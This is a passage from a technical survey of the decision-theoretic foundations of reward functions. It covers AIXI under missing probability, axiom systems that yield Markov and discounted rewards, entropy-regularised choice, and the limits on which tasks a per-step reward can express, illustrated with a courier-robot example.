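Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a rigorous treatment of AIXI with its reward replaced by a general utility over histories. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Without this condition, an agent might have a utility of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t and 0 for never pressing it. Waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. A utility function that is 1 if A occurs at every step and 0 otherwise is also discontinuous, but it does have a best policy.

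A general utility also exposes a problem in AIXI's predictions. Some of the programs AIXI uses stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all in advance, so AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1. Suppose AIXI assigns probability 0.5 to an open bridge and 0.3 to a closed one, leaving 0.2 unassigned, and that an open bridge has utility 10 and a closed one 4.

The missing 0.2 is usually interpreted as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that its history ends. The utility function then has to assign a utility to histories that stop early. If death has a utility of 0, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2.

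Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing 0.2 as ignorance instead. The bridge will be open or closed, but the agent doesn't know how to divide the 0.2 between them. They evaluate each policy by the division that is worst for it, using a formula called the *Choquet integral*. The worst division here gives all of the 0.2 to the closed bridge, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

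The two interpretations agree when rewards are discounted, never negative and can be 0, because the worst outcome after the predictions stop is to receive 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. Otherwise, they can recommend different actions. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is a ½ chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

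| | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing probability is death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Missing probability is ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |

If stopping means death, the agent should choose action 1. But no reward in this example is below 1, so an ignorant agent that assumes the worst still expects at least 1 at every later step, and it should choose action 2.

Negative rewards make the choice of interpretation matter more. If every step earns −1, death is an improvement, as it was for the robot that drove into the river. Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent assumes that the worst possible rewards continue after its predictions stop, so it has no reason to seek that outcome. This worst-case value can also be approximated from below whenever the utility function and the agent's predictions can be, which is not always true of the value under the death interpretation.

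Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the real chance of death. They also accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Another option is to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, though they see no canonical way to do this. In the bridge example, rescaling gives probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, for an expected utility of 7.75.

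## Axioms that turn preferences into a reward function, 2019–2026

A designer whose preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has a utility u(h) for every finite history h, and she can always reward each step t with the change it makes:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

However, such a reward can depend on the whole history. If the courier's owner values two days of deliveries at the square root of the total number of parcels, delivering 10 parcels on the second day gets a reward of 3.16 after an empty first day and 1.31 after a first day of 10. If ten steps are possible at every moment, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, and the designer may need a separate number for each. A Markov reward would need only ten numbers, one for each possible step. Since 2019, several papers have shown which further condition on the designer's preferences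 makes those ten numbers sufficient.

### Ignoring the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from an MDP without rewards. A step consists of a state, an action and the next state, and the preferences cover lotteries over all finite histories that the environment allows. Their first additional axiom is *memorylessness*. Write h·L for the history h followed by the lottery L. For any h, and any lotteries L and M over what happens next,

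h·L ≽ h·M exactly when L ≽ M.

The owner with the square root of the total violates this, because a good first day makes her less cautious on the second.

The axiom leads to a reward by a short argument. Choose u so that the empty history has utility 0, and fix a step t. We can rank lotteries over what follows t either by u(L) or by u(t·L), and memorylessness makes the two rankings the same. Both are expected utilities, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem one must be a positive affine transformation of the other:

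u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h), with m(t) above 0.

If h is the empty history, this gives r(t) = u(t), so the reward is the utility of the step on its own. The *reward multiplier* m(t) scales everything that comes after the step. A history of three steps has the utility

r(t₁) + m(t₁) r(t₂) + m(t₁) m(t₂) r(t₃),

which is the ordinary discounted return if every multiplier equals γ. The designer now needs two numbers for each step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also prove that the best policy needs to know only the current state, provided the utilities of endless runs converge.

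The multiplier doesn't have to represent impatience. Suppose the owner's utility for a total of x parcels is 1 − e^(−0.1x), which is the exponential utility from the dynamic programming example with a constant added. If the robot delivers x parcels in one step and y afterwards, then

1 − e^(−0.1(x + y)) = (1 − e^(−0.1x)) + e^(−0.1x) × (1 − e^(−0.1y)).

This has the required form. Delivering 4 parcels has a reward of 0.33 and a multiplier of 0.67, and delivering 10 has a reward of 0.63 and a multiplier of 0.37. A robot that maximises the expected sum will be risk-averse about how many parcels it delivers, because each delivery makes later ones count for less.

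Multipliers can also make it misleading to judge the parts of a trip separately. Suppose the robot can reach a junction by a smooth lane, with a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 0.5, or by a rough lane, with a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 1. From the junction, it can take a road worth 6 or one worth 5. Taking the option with the higher reward on both legs gives 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, while taking the one with the lower reward on both gives 2 + 1 × 5 = 7.

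### Removing the multiplier

To get a plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Memorylessness lets us replace a past that the whole lottery shares, and additivity extends this to a past that only part of the lottery shares. If one lottery gives h·L with probability p and otherwise N, and another gives h·M with probability p and otherwise K, then which lottery is better must not change when h is replaced in both by a different history that ends in the same state.

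To see why this forces every multiplier to be 1, start with a trivial indifference. An even chance of h or nothing is exactly as good as an even chance of nothing or h. Now put the step t in front of the first item on each side:

½(t·h) + ½(nothing) ~ ½t + ½h.

By additivity, the two sides are still equally good, so r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h). If u(h) is not zero, m(t) must be 1. If everything that can follow t has zero utility, m(t) has no effect, so we can set it to 1.

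If t delivers 10 parcels and h delivers 4, the left side is an even chance of 14 parcels or none, and the right side is an even chance of 10 or 4. Someone who is risk-neutral about parcels is indifferent between them, but the owner with exponential utility values the first at 0.38 and the second at 0.48. So additivity is a demanding condition, much like Keeney and Raiffa's additive independence. Keeney and Raiffa's theorem assumes that any value of one attribute can occur with any value of another. But many combinations of steps are impossible, because each step must start where the last one ended. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give this as the reason they need stronger axioms.

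They admit that additivity is hard to interpret and suggest checking one of its consequences. If part of a history is fixed, we should be able to optimise the rest without looking at the fixed part. But they warn that passing this check does not establish additivity. The exponential owner passes it, since parcels already delivered never affect her next choice, yet she violates the axiom.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reconcile a multiplier of 1 with discounting by treating a discount factor of 0.9 as a 10% chance that the run ends after each step. The utility of any particular history is still a plain sum of its rewards, but the expected total gives the second reward a weight of 0.9 and the third a weight of 0.81.

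Additivity also reduces the number of questions a designer has to ask. If the trip from the depot to the junction is worth 3 and the trip from the depot through the junction to the customer is worth 9, the last leg must be worth 6. Questions about runs that start at the depot are therefore enough for her to work out the value of every part of a run the robot could make.

Their strictest axiom, *path-obliviousness*, makes only the first and last states of a history matter. Utility then has the form

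u(h) = φ(last state) − φ(first state).

We can construct φ by picking a state from which the agent can reach all the others. The φ of any other state is then the φ of that first state plus the utility of any path between them, since the axiom implies that all such paths are equally good. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples of path-oblivious goals, and gymnastics and diving as exceptions, because judges score the whole performance. For a parcel, φ might be 0 at the depot, 4 in a locker and 10 at the customer's door. Moving it from the locker to the door then earns 6, and taking it from the locker back to the depot earns −4. Potential-based shaping also adds differences in potential, but it requires a potential of 0 wherever a run can end so that the goal stays the same, whereas a path-oblivious goal depends only on the differences in φ between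 possible end states.

### Discounts that depend on the step

Silviu Pitis had derived a reward with a multiplier three years earlier, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. His example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can step down one level at a time, but it can't climb back up. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The table compares the intended utilities of seven plans with those produced by the best available rewards and a fixed discount factor of 0.9.

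| Plan | Intended utility | With a fixed discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle and step down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, stay one step, then step down | 70 | 70 |
| Start high and step down twice | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, stay one step, then step down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | −20 |
| Stay high | 50 | −30 |

The first five plans determine the rewards. One step along the middle path must earn 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and one step along the high path must earn 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Repeated forever, these rewards have discounted totals of −20 and −30, which puts the two paths in the wrong order. Choosing a different fixed discount doesn't help. For any γ below 1, the middle path is worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ) and the high path (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ), so the middle path is always worth exactly 10 more.

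The example works if the discount can depend on the step. In the paper's supplement, a step along the high path earns 25 with a discount of 0.5, and one along the middle path earns 0 with a discount of 0.875. Staying high forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying one step before going down is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as intended. In 2017, Martha White had proposed discounts that depend on the transition for practical reasons. Pitis argues for them from preferences.

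The preferences in that argument are between *prospects* instead of histories. A prospect is a starting state together with a complete policy, so none of its uncertainty has been resolved yet. Besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the main requirement is *dynamic consistency*, which means that the agent ranks plans for the next step onwards in the same way just before and just after it takes an action. The argument from uniqueness that worked for memorylessness then gives

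U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′, Π),

where Π is the plan for the remaining steps. This requires preferences that do not depend on earlier history, or a designer who has put whatever matters about that history into the process state.

Nothing in this derivation keeps the discount below 1. The paper requires only that, under any policy, the far future eventually stops mattering, a condition it calls *horizon continuity*. Suppose a step along the high path earns 25 and multiplies everything later by 1.5, but half the time the agent trips and slides to the middle path, from which its best plan is worth 80. If x is the value of trying to stay high, then

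x = 25 + 1.5 × (½x + ½ × 80), which gives x = 340.

A history in which the agent never trips would have an infinite total, but its probability is zero. Earlier economists derived a similar formula and concluded that no discount could exceed 1, because repeating the same step forever would make utility grow without limit. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* argues that they assumed preferences over every conceivable sequence, including impossible ones. A chess player, for example, doesn't need to evaluate a game in which White plays the same opening move forever.

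A fixed discount can still be good enough for an agent that plays perfectly. For any γ below 1, the paper constructs a unique reward function that gives every state its correct optimal value and keeps the best policy optimal. The fixed discount of 0.9 in the table gives the correct values for stepping down immediately from either upper path, which is what the agent should do. The errors affect plans that a perfect agent would never follow. If an agent can't find the best policy and must settle for one of these plans, the fixed discount will lead it to stay in the middle when it should stay high.

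### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues return to preferences over histories and look for a single condition that covers all the usual ways of adding up rewards. Suppose that taking a step t first reduces the difference between two later histories, A and B, by a factor γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

To state this as a preference, move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t). Each side is then the utility of a lottery, so the condition becomes

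1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

The *temporal γ-indifference* axiom must hold for all A and B, which can be histories or lotteries over them, with a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step t. If γ(t) = 1 and A and B are equally likely, the person with these preferences doesn't mind whether t comes before A or before B. She has the same chance of going through t in both cases, and she must not care whether it delays the one she prefers.

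The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. To derive the formula from the axiom, let A be h and B the empty history.

We can recover r and γ from a few utilities. Suppose u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0, u(t·A) = 2.5 and u(t·B) = 2. Adding the step t reduces the difference in utility between A and B from 1 to 0.5, so γ(t) = 0.5. Then r(t) = u(t·B) − γ(t) × u(B) = 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 2. The lotteries in the axiom have weights of ⅔ and ⅓, and both are worth 5/3, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ × 0 = ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 1.

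Two histories with different utilities always give some value for the ratio, so testing the axiom requires a third. If u(C) = 4, then u(t·C) must be 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If the owner's answers imply 3 instead, no Markov reward on these steps represents her preferences. A utility equal to the square root of total parcels delivered fails this test, because the discount after a delivery t of 10 parcels depends on which histories are compared. Comparing 0 with 4 later parcels gives a discount of (√14 − √10)/(√4 − √0), or about 0.29, while comparing 4 with 10 gives (√20 − √14)/(√10 − √4), or about 0.63.

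If the axioms hold, the designer can use an algorithm by Bowling and colleagues that compares only single steps and the same steps taken twice. It finds the utility of each option by varying the odds of a lottery between the best and worst options until the owner is indifferent between the lottery and that option. Taking t twice is worth r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so when r(t) is not zero, the discount γ(t) is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. In the example above, one step is worth 2 and two are worth 3, so the discount is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. The algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps, but the algorithm assumes the axioms instead of testing them.

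The new axiom is almost the same as memorylessness, except that it caps the discount at 1. Bowling and colleagues state that the two become equivalent if γ can be any number from 0 upwards, but their proof assumes γ is above 0. If γ(t) = 0, the owner doesn't care what happens after t, which violates memorylessness if she would have a preference between the same outcomes had t not come first. This exception is useful in practice because a discount of 0 can mark the end of an episode.

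### Totals, averages and episodes

The discount function also determines which kind of return the agent maximises. If γ is a constant below 1, the agent maximises the usual discounted return. If γ is 1 except at steps that end an episode, where it is 0, the agent maximises the total reward for the episode. If γ is always 1, the return can be a total or a long-run average.

Using average reward requires a rule for comparing policies that run forever. Bowling and colleagues compare the lotteries over n-step histories that two policies produce, and weakly prefer one policy if its lottery is at least as good for every n from some point on. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step, while another earns 0.9 per step after an initial bonus of 50. The first overtakes the second after 500 steps and stays ahead, so it is better, which is consistent with its higher average. If both earned 1 per step, the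 policy with the initial bonus would be better.

The rule doesn't rank every pair of policies. If one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, the lead changes at every step, so neither policy stays ahead. Complete preferences over finite histories therefore don't guarantee complete preferences over policies.

### The agent's goals and the designer's goals

The ambiguity of "received" in the reward hypothesis matters because the agent and its designer may observe different things at the latest step. Bowling and colleagues first prove the theorem for *subjective goals*, which are preferences over the agent's own observations and actions.

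With *objective goals*, the preferences concern the designer's own observations, such as complaints that reach the courier's owner but not the robot. If her preferences over sequences of these observations satisfy the five axioms, the theorem gives a reward and a discount for each observation, which she sends to the robot.

Bowling and colleagues have her apply the discounts before sending the reward, so that the robot only has to add up what it receives. If the first two steps have discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, a reward of 10 for the third step reaches the robot as 4.5. The same delivery can then earn different amounts at different times. Bowling and colleagues mention sending the reward and the discount separately as a plausible alternative.

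Her observations can also include a record of the past, such as the running total that made the square-root reward Markov in the dynamic programming example. With such a record, many goals that fail the axiom on the robot's observations satisfy it on hers, but the robot may then need its own memory to predict its reward.

### Why shaping is still allowed

Under the theorem, the reward is also unique except for its scale. This seems to contradict potential-based shaping, which changes rewards by more than a scale factor but leaves the best policy the same.

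The two results preserve different things. In the corridor from the earlier shaping example, the step from the start to the middle originally earned 0, and the step from the middle to the goal earned 1. After shaping, they earned 0.22 and 0.20. Shaping therefore reverses the order of these two one-step histories, so the shaped reward represents different preferences over histories. But a robot that starts at the beginning of the corridor never has to choose between them. Because every policy starts in the same place, shaping lowers the return of every completed run by the same amount, 0.5.

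Someone who ranks all finite histories therefore gives much more information than someone who ranks policies in one environment, enough to fix the reward. It is less clear whether anyone has such preferences. Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to an environment, so their histories include every sequence of observations and actions, even one that puts the robot at the depot at one step and across the river at the next. Ranking such histories is rather like ranking Savage's six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid part of the problem by including only histories that the environment allows.

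### Missing preferences and what might have happened

All these theorems assume completeness, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is easy to mistake being unable to decide for being indifferent. Suppose the owner can't decide whether a small reduction in accidents is worth an extra ten minutes per delivery. If she is indifferent, a slight improvement to either option, such as saving one minute, should make her prefer it. If she still can't decide, she wasn't indifferent and her preferences are incomplete, so a designer who writes down a single reward for her is making the comparison for her. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared, and note that Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962.

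Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects to starting from preferences over histories. People often judge a history partly by what might have happened instead, so it is unclear why their preferences between histories should satisfy independence. He even doubts asymmetry, the requirement that nobody strictly prefers A to B and also B to A.

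Suppose a robot can speed past a school, meet nobody and deliver on time, or take a safer road and arrive five minutes late. Its owner may prefer the first history for its result or the second for the robot's care. She may also think worse of the uneventful drive past the school if it carried a 1% risk of an accident than if the school was closed for the holidays. Expected utility gives a history the same value regardless of what else could have happened, so her preferences violate the independence axiom.

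If the environment is fixed, she can account for some of the risk by penalising speed near an open school, since that part depends only on the state and action. But the risk also depends on what the robot would have done next. A robot that would have braked for a child and one that would not can have the same history. Prospects distinguish them because each prospect includes a complete policy, and the second robot's policy has a lower expected utility.

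Prospects, however, are much harder to compare than histories. A person can watch two recorded runs and choose one, but can't watch a plan for every contingency. Pitis acknowledged in 2019 that an agent only chooses between prospects that start from its current state. To compare the rest, he imagined a designer choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance" about which state the agent would be in. Histories are therefore more practical for collecting preferences, while prospects are better for someone who cares about recklessness.

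Independence also implies that the ranking of two ways to continue a history should not change when that history goes from possible to certain. Bowling and colleagues think this requirement is harder to reject than the axiom itself. Buchak's cautious ticket-holder violates this requirement when she wants to switch gambles after learning that her ticket is among the first eleven.

### Chance and choice

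Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward an agent for choosing at random. They add a bonus proportional to the *entropy* of its policy,

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

which is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. If the bonus is H(π)/β, the best policy is the Boltzmann formula already used to model people who make mistakes. Designers use the bonus because it encourages exploration and makes learning more robust, but it conflicts with independence. If two routes are each worth 5, any lottery between them should also be worth 5. With β = 1, an agent that chooses between them at random values its position at 5 + ln 2, or about 5.69.

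In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (July 2026), Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. He applies independence only to randomness in the environment, using prospects in which the agent's own policy is deterministic. The agent's position is worth exactly 5 if a coin toss it can't control decides the route, but can be worth more if the agent decides, because it still has the option of doing something else.

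Two further kinds of axiom apply when the agent chooses. Let q be the value of each action.

1. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, and the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if we removed it.
2. *Monotonicity*: a better action has a higher probability, and improving an action never makes the agent's position worse.

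Given at least three actions, a discount below 1 and a Bellman equation that still averages over chance in the usual way, these axioms hold exactly when, for some β above 0,

π(a) is proportional to e^(βq(a)), and V = (1/β) ln Σ e^(βq(a)).

This V equals the average value of the actions plus the entropy bonus. Replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with this V gives the *soft Bellman equation*.

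The exponential comes from comparing three actions. The odds of a against c must equal the odds of a against b multiplied by the odds of b against c, while the differences in value add up. An increasing function that turns sums into products must be exponential. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the actions violates the first axiom. With routes worth 7 and 5, it takes the first 19 times as often as the second, but if we add a route worth 8, it takes the original two equally often.

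The part about removing actions fixes the size of the bonus. With routes worth 7 and 5 and β = 1, the agent takes the better one 88% of the time, and V is about 7.13. Removing the worse route lowers V by 0.13, and 1 − e^(−0.13) is about 0.12, the probability of taking that route. Removing the better one lowers V by 2.13, and the same formula gives 0.88. Pitis calls this a strong assumption on which much of the theorem depends. He also assumes that being able to choose is valuable.

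The owner doesn't have to share that premise. If she cares only about parcels, a robot that randomises between two equally good routes is worth no more to her than one that always takes the same route. The axioms can justify the bonus as part of the agent's design, but they don't make it part of her utility. Pitis proves that the expected return without the bonus never falls as β rises, so a higher β is never worse by the owner's standards.

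The bonus can also leave the soft Bellman equation without a finite solution when discounts exceed 1. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, and a risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. Always choosing the safe action is best and has a value of 20. But a Boltzmann agent gives every action some probability, and if β is below about 0.38, the equation has no finite solution. Horizon continuity excludes this example because the far future never becomes negligible under a policy of always taking the risky action.

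The first axiom is also unsuitable when some actions are nearly the same. Pitis describes a language model choosing among ten paraphrases of one response and a single different response, all equally good. The Boltzmann formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%, although there are only two distinct responses. In such cases, economists group similar options, choosing a group first and then an option within it. The designer then has to decide which actions count as similar, because the rewards don't contain that information.

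## Goals that a per-step reward cannot express, 2020–2026

The theorems about Markov rewards start from a designer's preferences over every possible history or prospect, but few designers have such preferences. They are more likely to know which behaviors are acceptable, or that one run went better than another. Abel and colleagues asked when a Markov reward can express a goal stated in these simpler ways. They assumed that the designer knows the environment, which has finitely many states and actions, and that the discount factor is fixed. A policy in their setting picks one action for each state.

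They considered three kinds of task:

1. A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make all of them equally good and every other policy worse.
2. An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
3. An ordering of histories of a fixed length. For example, the designer might ask for the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

Naming only the best policy leaves the other policies unranked. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Ranking them matters if the agent may never learn the best policy.

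A designer who wants one particular policy can simply give +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes for its current state, and −1 whenever it takes another. If runs never end, following the policy earns the maximum at every step, and a policy that departs from it in any state the agent reaches earns less. If runs can end early, 0 and −1 are safer, because +1 per step would reward prolonging the run. Either scheme requires the designer to know the right action in every state already. Bowling and colleagues dislike defining goals by behaviour for a similar reason, because the agent then needs only enough intelligence to carry out the policy.

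### Two counterexamples

The +1 and −1 reward has one gap, which concerns states the robot never reaches. Suppose the owner wants the courier robot to stay on the depot's side of a river but, if it were ever on the far side, to come back by the bridge and not the ferry. A robot that stays on the depot's side has the same history whether it would have taken the bridge or the ferry, so every reward function gives both policies the same return. The first counterexample from Abel and colleagues has this structure, with an acceptable and an unacceptable policy that differ only in a state neither reaches.

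Bowling and colleagues reply that this goal ranks one policy above another even though both produce the same results. They define goals by preferences over histories, so the example isn't a goal in their sense. The owner might answer that somebody could carry the robot across the river, but any chance of that makes the far bank reachable, and the +1 and −1 reward then distinguishes the two policies.

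The second counterexample is harder to dismiss. Suppose the robot makes one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon, each by the bridge or the tunnel. The owner wants it to use each route once a day, in either order. Let b₁ and t₁ be the rewards for the bridge and the tunnel in the morning, and b₂ and t₂ the rewards in the afternoon.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|
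| Bridge, then tunnel | Yes | b₁ + t₂ |
| Tunnel, then bridge | Yes | t₁ + b₂ |
| Bridge twice | No | b₁ + b₂ |
| Tunnel twice | No | t₁ + t₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to b₁ + b₂ + t₁ + t₂, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the afternoon doesn't help, because it changes both sums equally. The same problem arises in a grid when the designer wants an agent to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is.

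Here the owner's preferences violate the temporal γ-indifference axiom, which lets an earlier step shrink the difference between two later histories but not reverse it. The owner prefers the tunnel in the afternoon if the robot took the bridge in the morning, and the bridge if it took the tunnel. Bowling and colleagues point to a 2022 follow-up in which Abel and others repaired the example by enlarging the state. For the courier, the state only needs to include the morning's route. "Afternoon" becomes two process states, "afternoon after bridge" and "afternoon after tunnel", and a reward of 1 for switching routes then expresses the owner's preferences. This requires three process states instead of two.

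The result also depends on how strict the designer is. Suppose she accepts every policy except using the tunnel twice. If the three acceptable policies must earn the same total reward, the fourth must earn it too. If they only have to earn more than the fourth, a reward of 1 for each bridge trip and 0 for each tunnel trip is enough.

### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight on each state and action is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. Because these weights don't depend on the rewards, requiring one policy to have a higher return than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can solve many such inequalities efficiently. Given a set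 of acceptable policies, the algorithm uses linear programming to find rewards that give all of them the same return and their competitors a return at least ε lower. If there is a solution with ε greater than zero, it provides a suitable reward. Otherwise, no suitable Markov reward exists.

The program needs to compare the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, which differ from one of them in a single state. With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbours. Comparing with neighbours is enough because we can turn any policy into a best one through a series of improvements, changing the action in one state at a time. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through a neighbour before it reaches the acceptable set, so an acceptable policy that beats the neighbours also beats the starting policy.

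The algorithm works only if the rewards can be any numbers. If they must come from a short list, such as 0 and 1, even deciding whether a suitable reward exists can be NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for the general case.

To measure how often a reward cannot express a task, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. Their standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and the standard set had two policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Such failures became more common as the acceptable policies became more numerous or less alike. Many more sets were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others and did not also have to be equally good. These results show that the counterexamples aren't isolated cases, but a random pair of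 policies is not much like a task that somebody wants done, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often a reward fails to express a real goal.

A second experiment used a four-by-three grid with a goal worth +1 and a fire worth −1, in which the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious and never moved towards the fire. Over 50 repetitions of 250 short episodes, Q-learning quickly found one of them with the reward from the algorithm. With the ordinary reward, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The ordinary reward expresses a different goal, so this difference is not a defect, and the designed reward had the advantage of already encoding the acceptable policies.

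### When the environment can change

A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face can combine the inequalities from all the candidates and look for one reward that works in each. Such a reward may not exist, even if every environment has a suitable reward of its own. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the agent should take action A in room 1 and action B in room 2. In one building, A keeps the agent where it is and B moves it to the other room, so an agent that behaves correctly ends up staying in room 1. In another building the effects are swapped, and it ends up staying in room 2. A reward that depends only on the room would have to favour room 1 in the first building and room 2 in the second. Rewarding the actions directly would solve this case, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for such rewards.

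In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate drew attention to *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Suppose the owner wants the robot always to be able to get back to the depot. An island is fine in summer, when a ferry runs back, but not in winter, when the ferry stops. In either season, the designer can work out which places are traps and penalise them. But a penalty calculated for being on the island in winter is wrong in summer, just as the stored reward of 7 was wrong on the icy road. For one reward to work in both seasons, the process state would have to include the ferry timetable.

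### Constraints and several objectives

Many practical goals come with a limit. In a *constrained MDP*, the agent maximises one expected total while keeping another at or above a set level. Suppose the robot makes two trips a day. A fast trip delivers 2 parcels and a careful one delivers 1, and the city requires that fast trips be no more common than careful ones on average. If each fast trip scores −1 and each careful trip scores +1, the city's rule means that the expected total score must be at least 0.

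| Trips | Parcels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 4 | −2 |
| Fast, careful | 3 | 0 |
| Careful, fast | 3 | 0 |
| Careful, careful | 2 | 2 |

According to Bowling and colleagues, the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2020 that a weighted sum of rewards generally can't replace a constraint. In this example, the sum is the number of parcels plus the score times some weight λ, so a fast trip is worth 2 − λ and a careful one 1 + λ. If λ is below ½, the robot makes two fast trips and breaks the rule. If λ is above ½, it makes two careful trips and delivers fewer parcels than it could within the rule. At exactly ½, every plan is worth 3, including the one that breaks the rule.

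They use four histories like these, from an agent that chooses twice between two actions, to show that constrained goals can violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If the owner prefers any lottery that meets the city's limit to any that breaks it, and otherwise wants more parcels, she prefers two careful trips to two fast ones, which break the limit. When each option is mixed half and half with two careful trips, the first is still two careful trips, with 2 parcels. The second now averages a score of 0 and 3 parcels, so it meets the limit and she prefers it. Mixing both options with the same lottery has reversed her preference, which the independence axiom forbids.

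Continuity fails as well. She prefers one trip of each kind to two careful trips, and two careful trips to two fast ones. But no lottery between the best and worst of these is exactly as good to her as the middle one. One trip of each kind has a score of exactly 0, so adding any chance of two fast trips breaks the limit.

With one trip a day, the best legal policy is to choose between the two trips by tossing a coin, which averages 1.5 parcels. An expected sum of Markov rewards values the coin toss at the average of the two trips, so it cannot rank the coin toss above both.

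The reason for the limit determines whether this is a problem for rewards or for the constraint. If fast trips are bad because they injure people, each one presumably does about the same harm, so a fixed penalty per fast trip describes the owner's concern better than a limit does. If the limit is a legal quota, she may care about staying under the limit itself.

Some owners would put safety first and count parcels only to break ties. Bowling and colleagues trace the theory of such preferences to Melvin Hausner, who dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and obtained a utility with several components. They also report Miura's 2022 result that vector rewards, with one entry per objective, can express strictly more tasks than scalar ones. In the bridge and tunnel example, one entry counts bridge trips, the other counts tunnel trips, and a policy passes if it averages at least one of each per day.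 Among policies that don't randomise, only the two acceptable ones pass. But a robot that tosses a coin before every trip to choose its route also passes, although it uses the same route twice on half of all days.

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. They counted one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They compared whole rankings, not only the best policy, because training often does not find the best policy.

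One of the 17 is *linear temporal logic*, which states a goal as a formula that a run makes true or false, such as "never enter the cobbled street". The agent maximises the probability that the formula is true. Suppose one robot enters the street on one trip in a million and another enters it on every second trip. Over an endless run both are certain to enter it eventually, so both satisfy the formula with probability 0, while a robot that never enters satisfies it with probability 1. A discounted Markov reward can't reproduce this ranking. Its expected return changes gradually with how often the robot enters, so it can't be the same for every nonzero frequency and higher at zero.

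Subramani and colleagues prove that temporal logic, long-run average reward, reward machines, nonlinear functions of Markov rewards and rewards with a bonus such as entropy can each express some task that the other four cannot, so temporal logic is not the better language overall. A few very general formalisms can express everything that the formalisms below them in expressiveness can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no current method could optimise these in general.

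### Two owners with different patience

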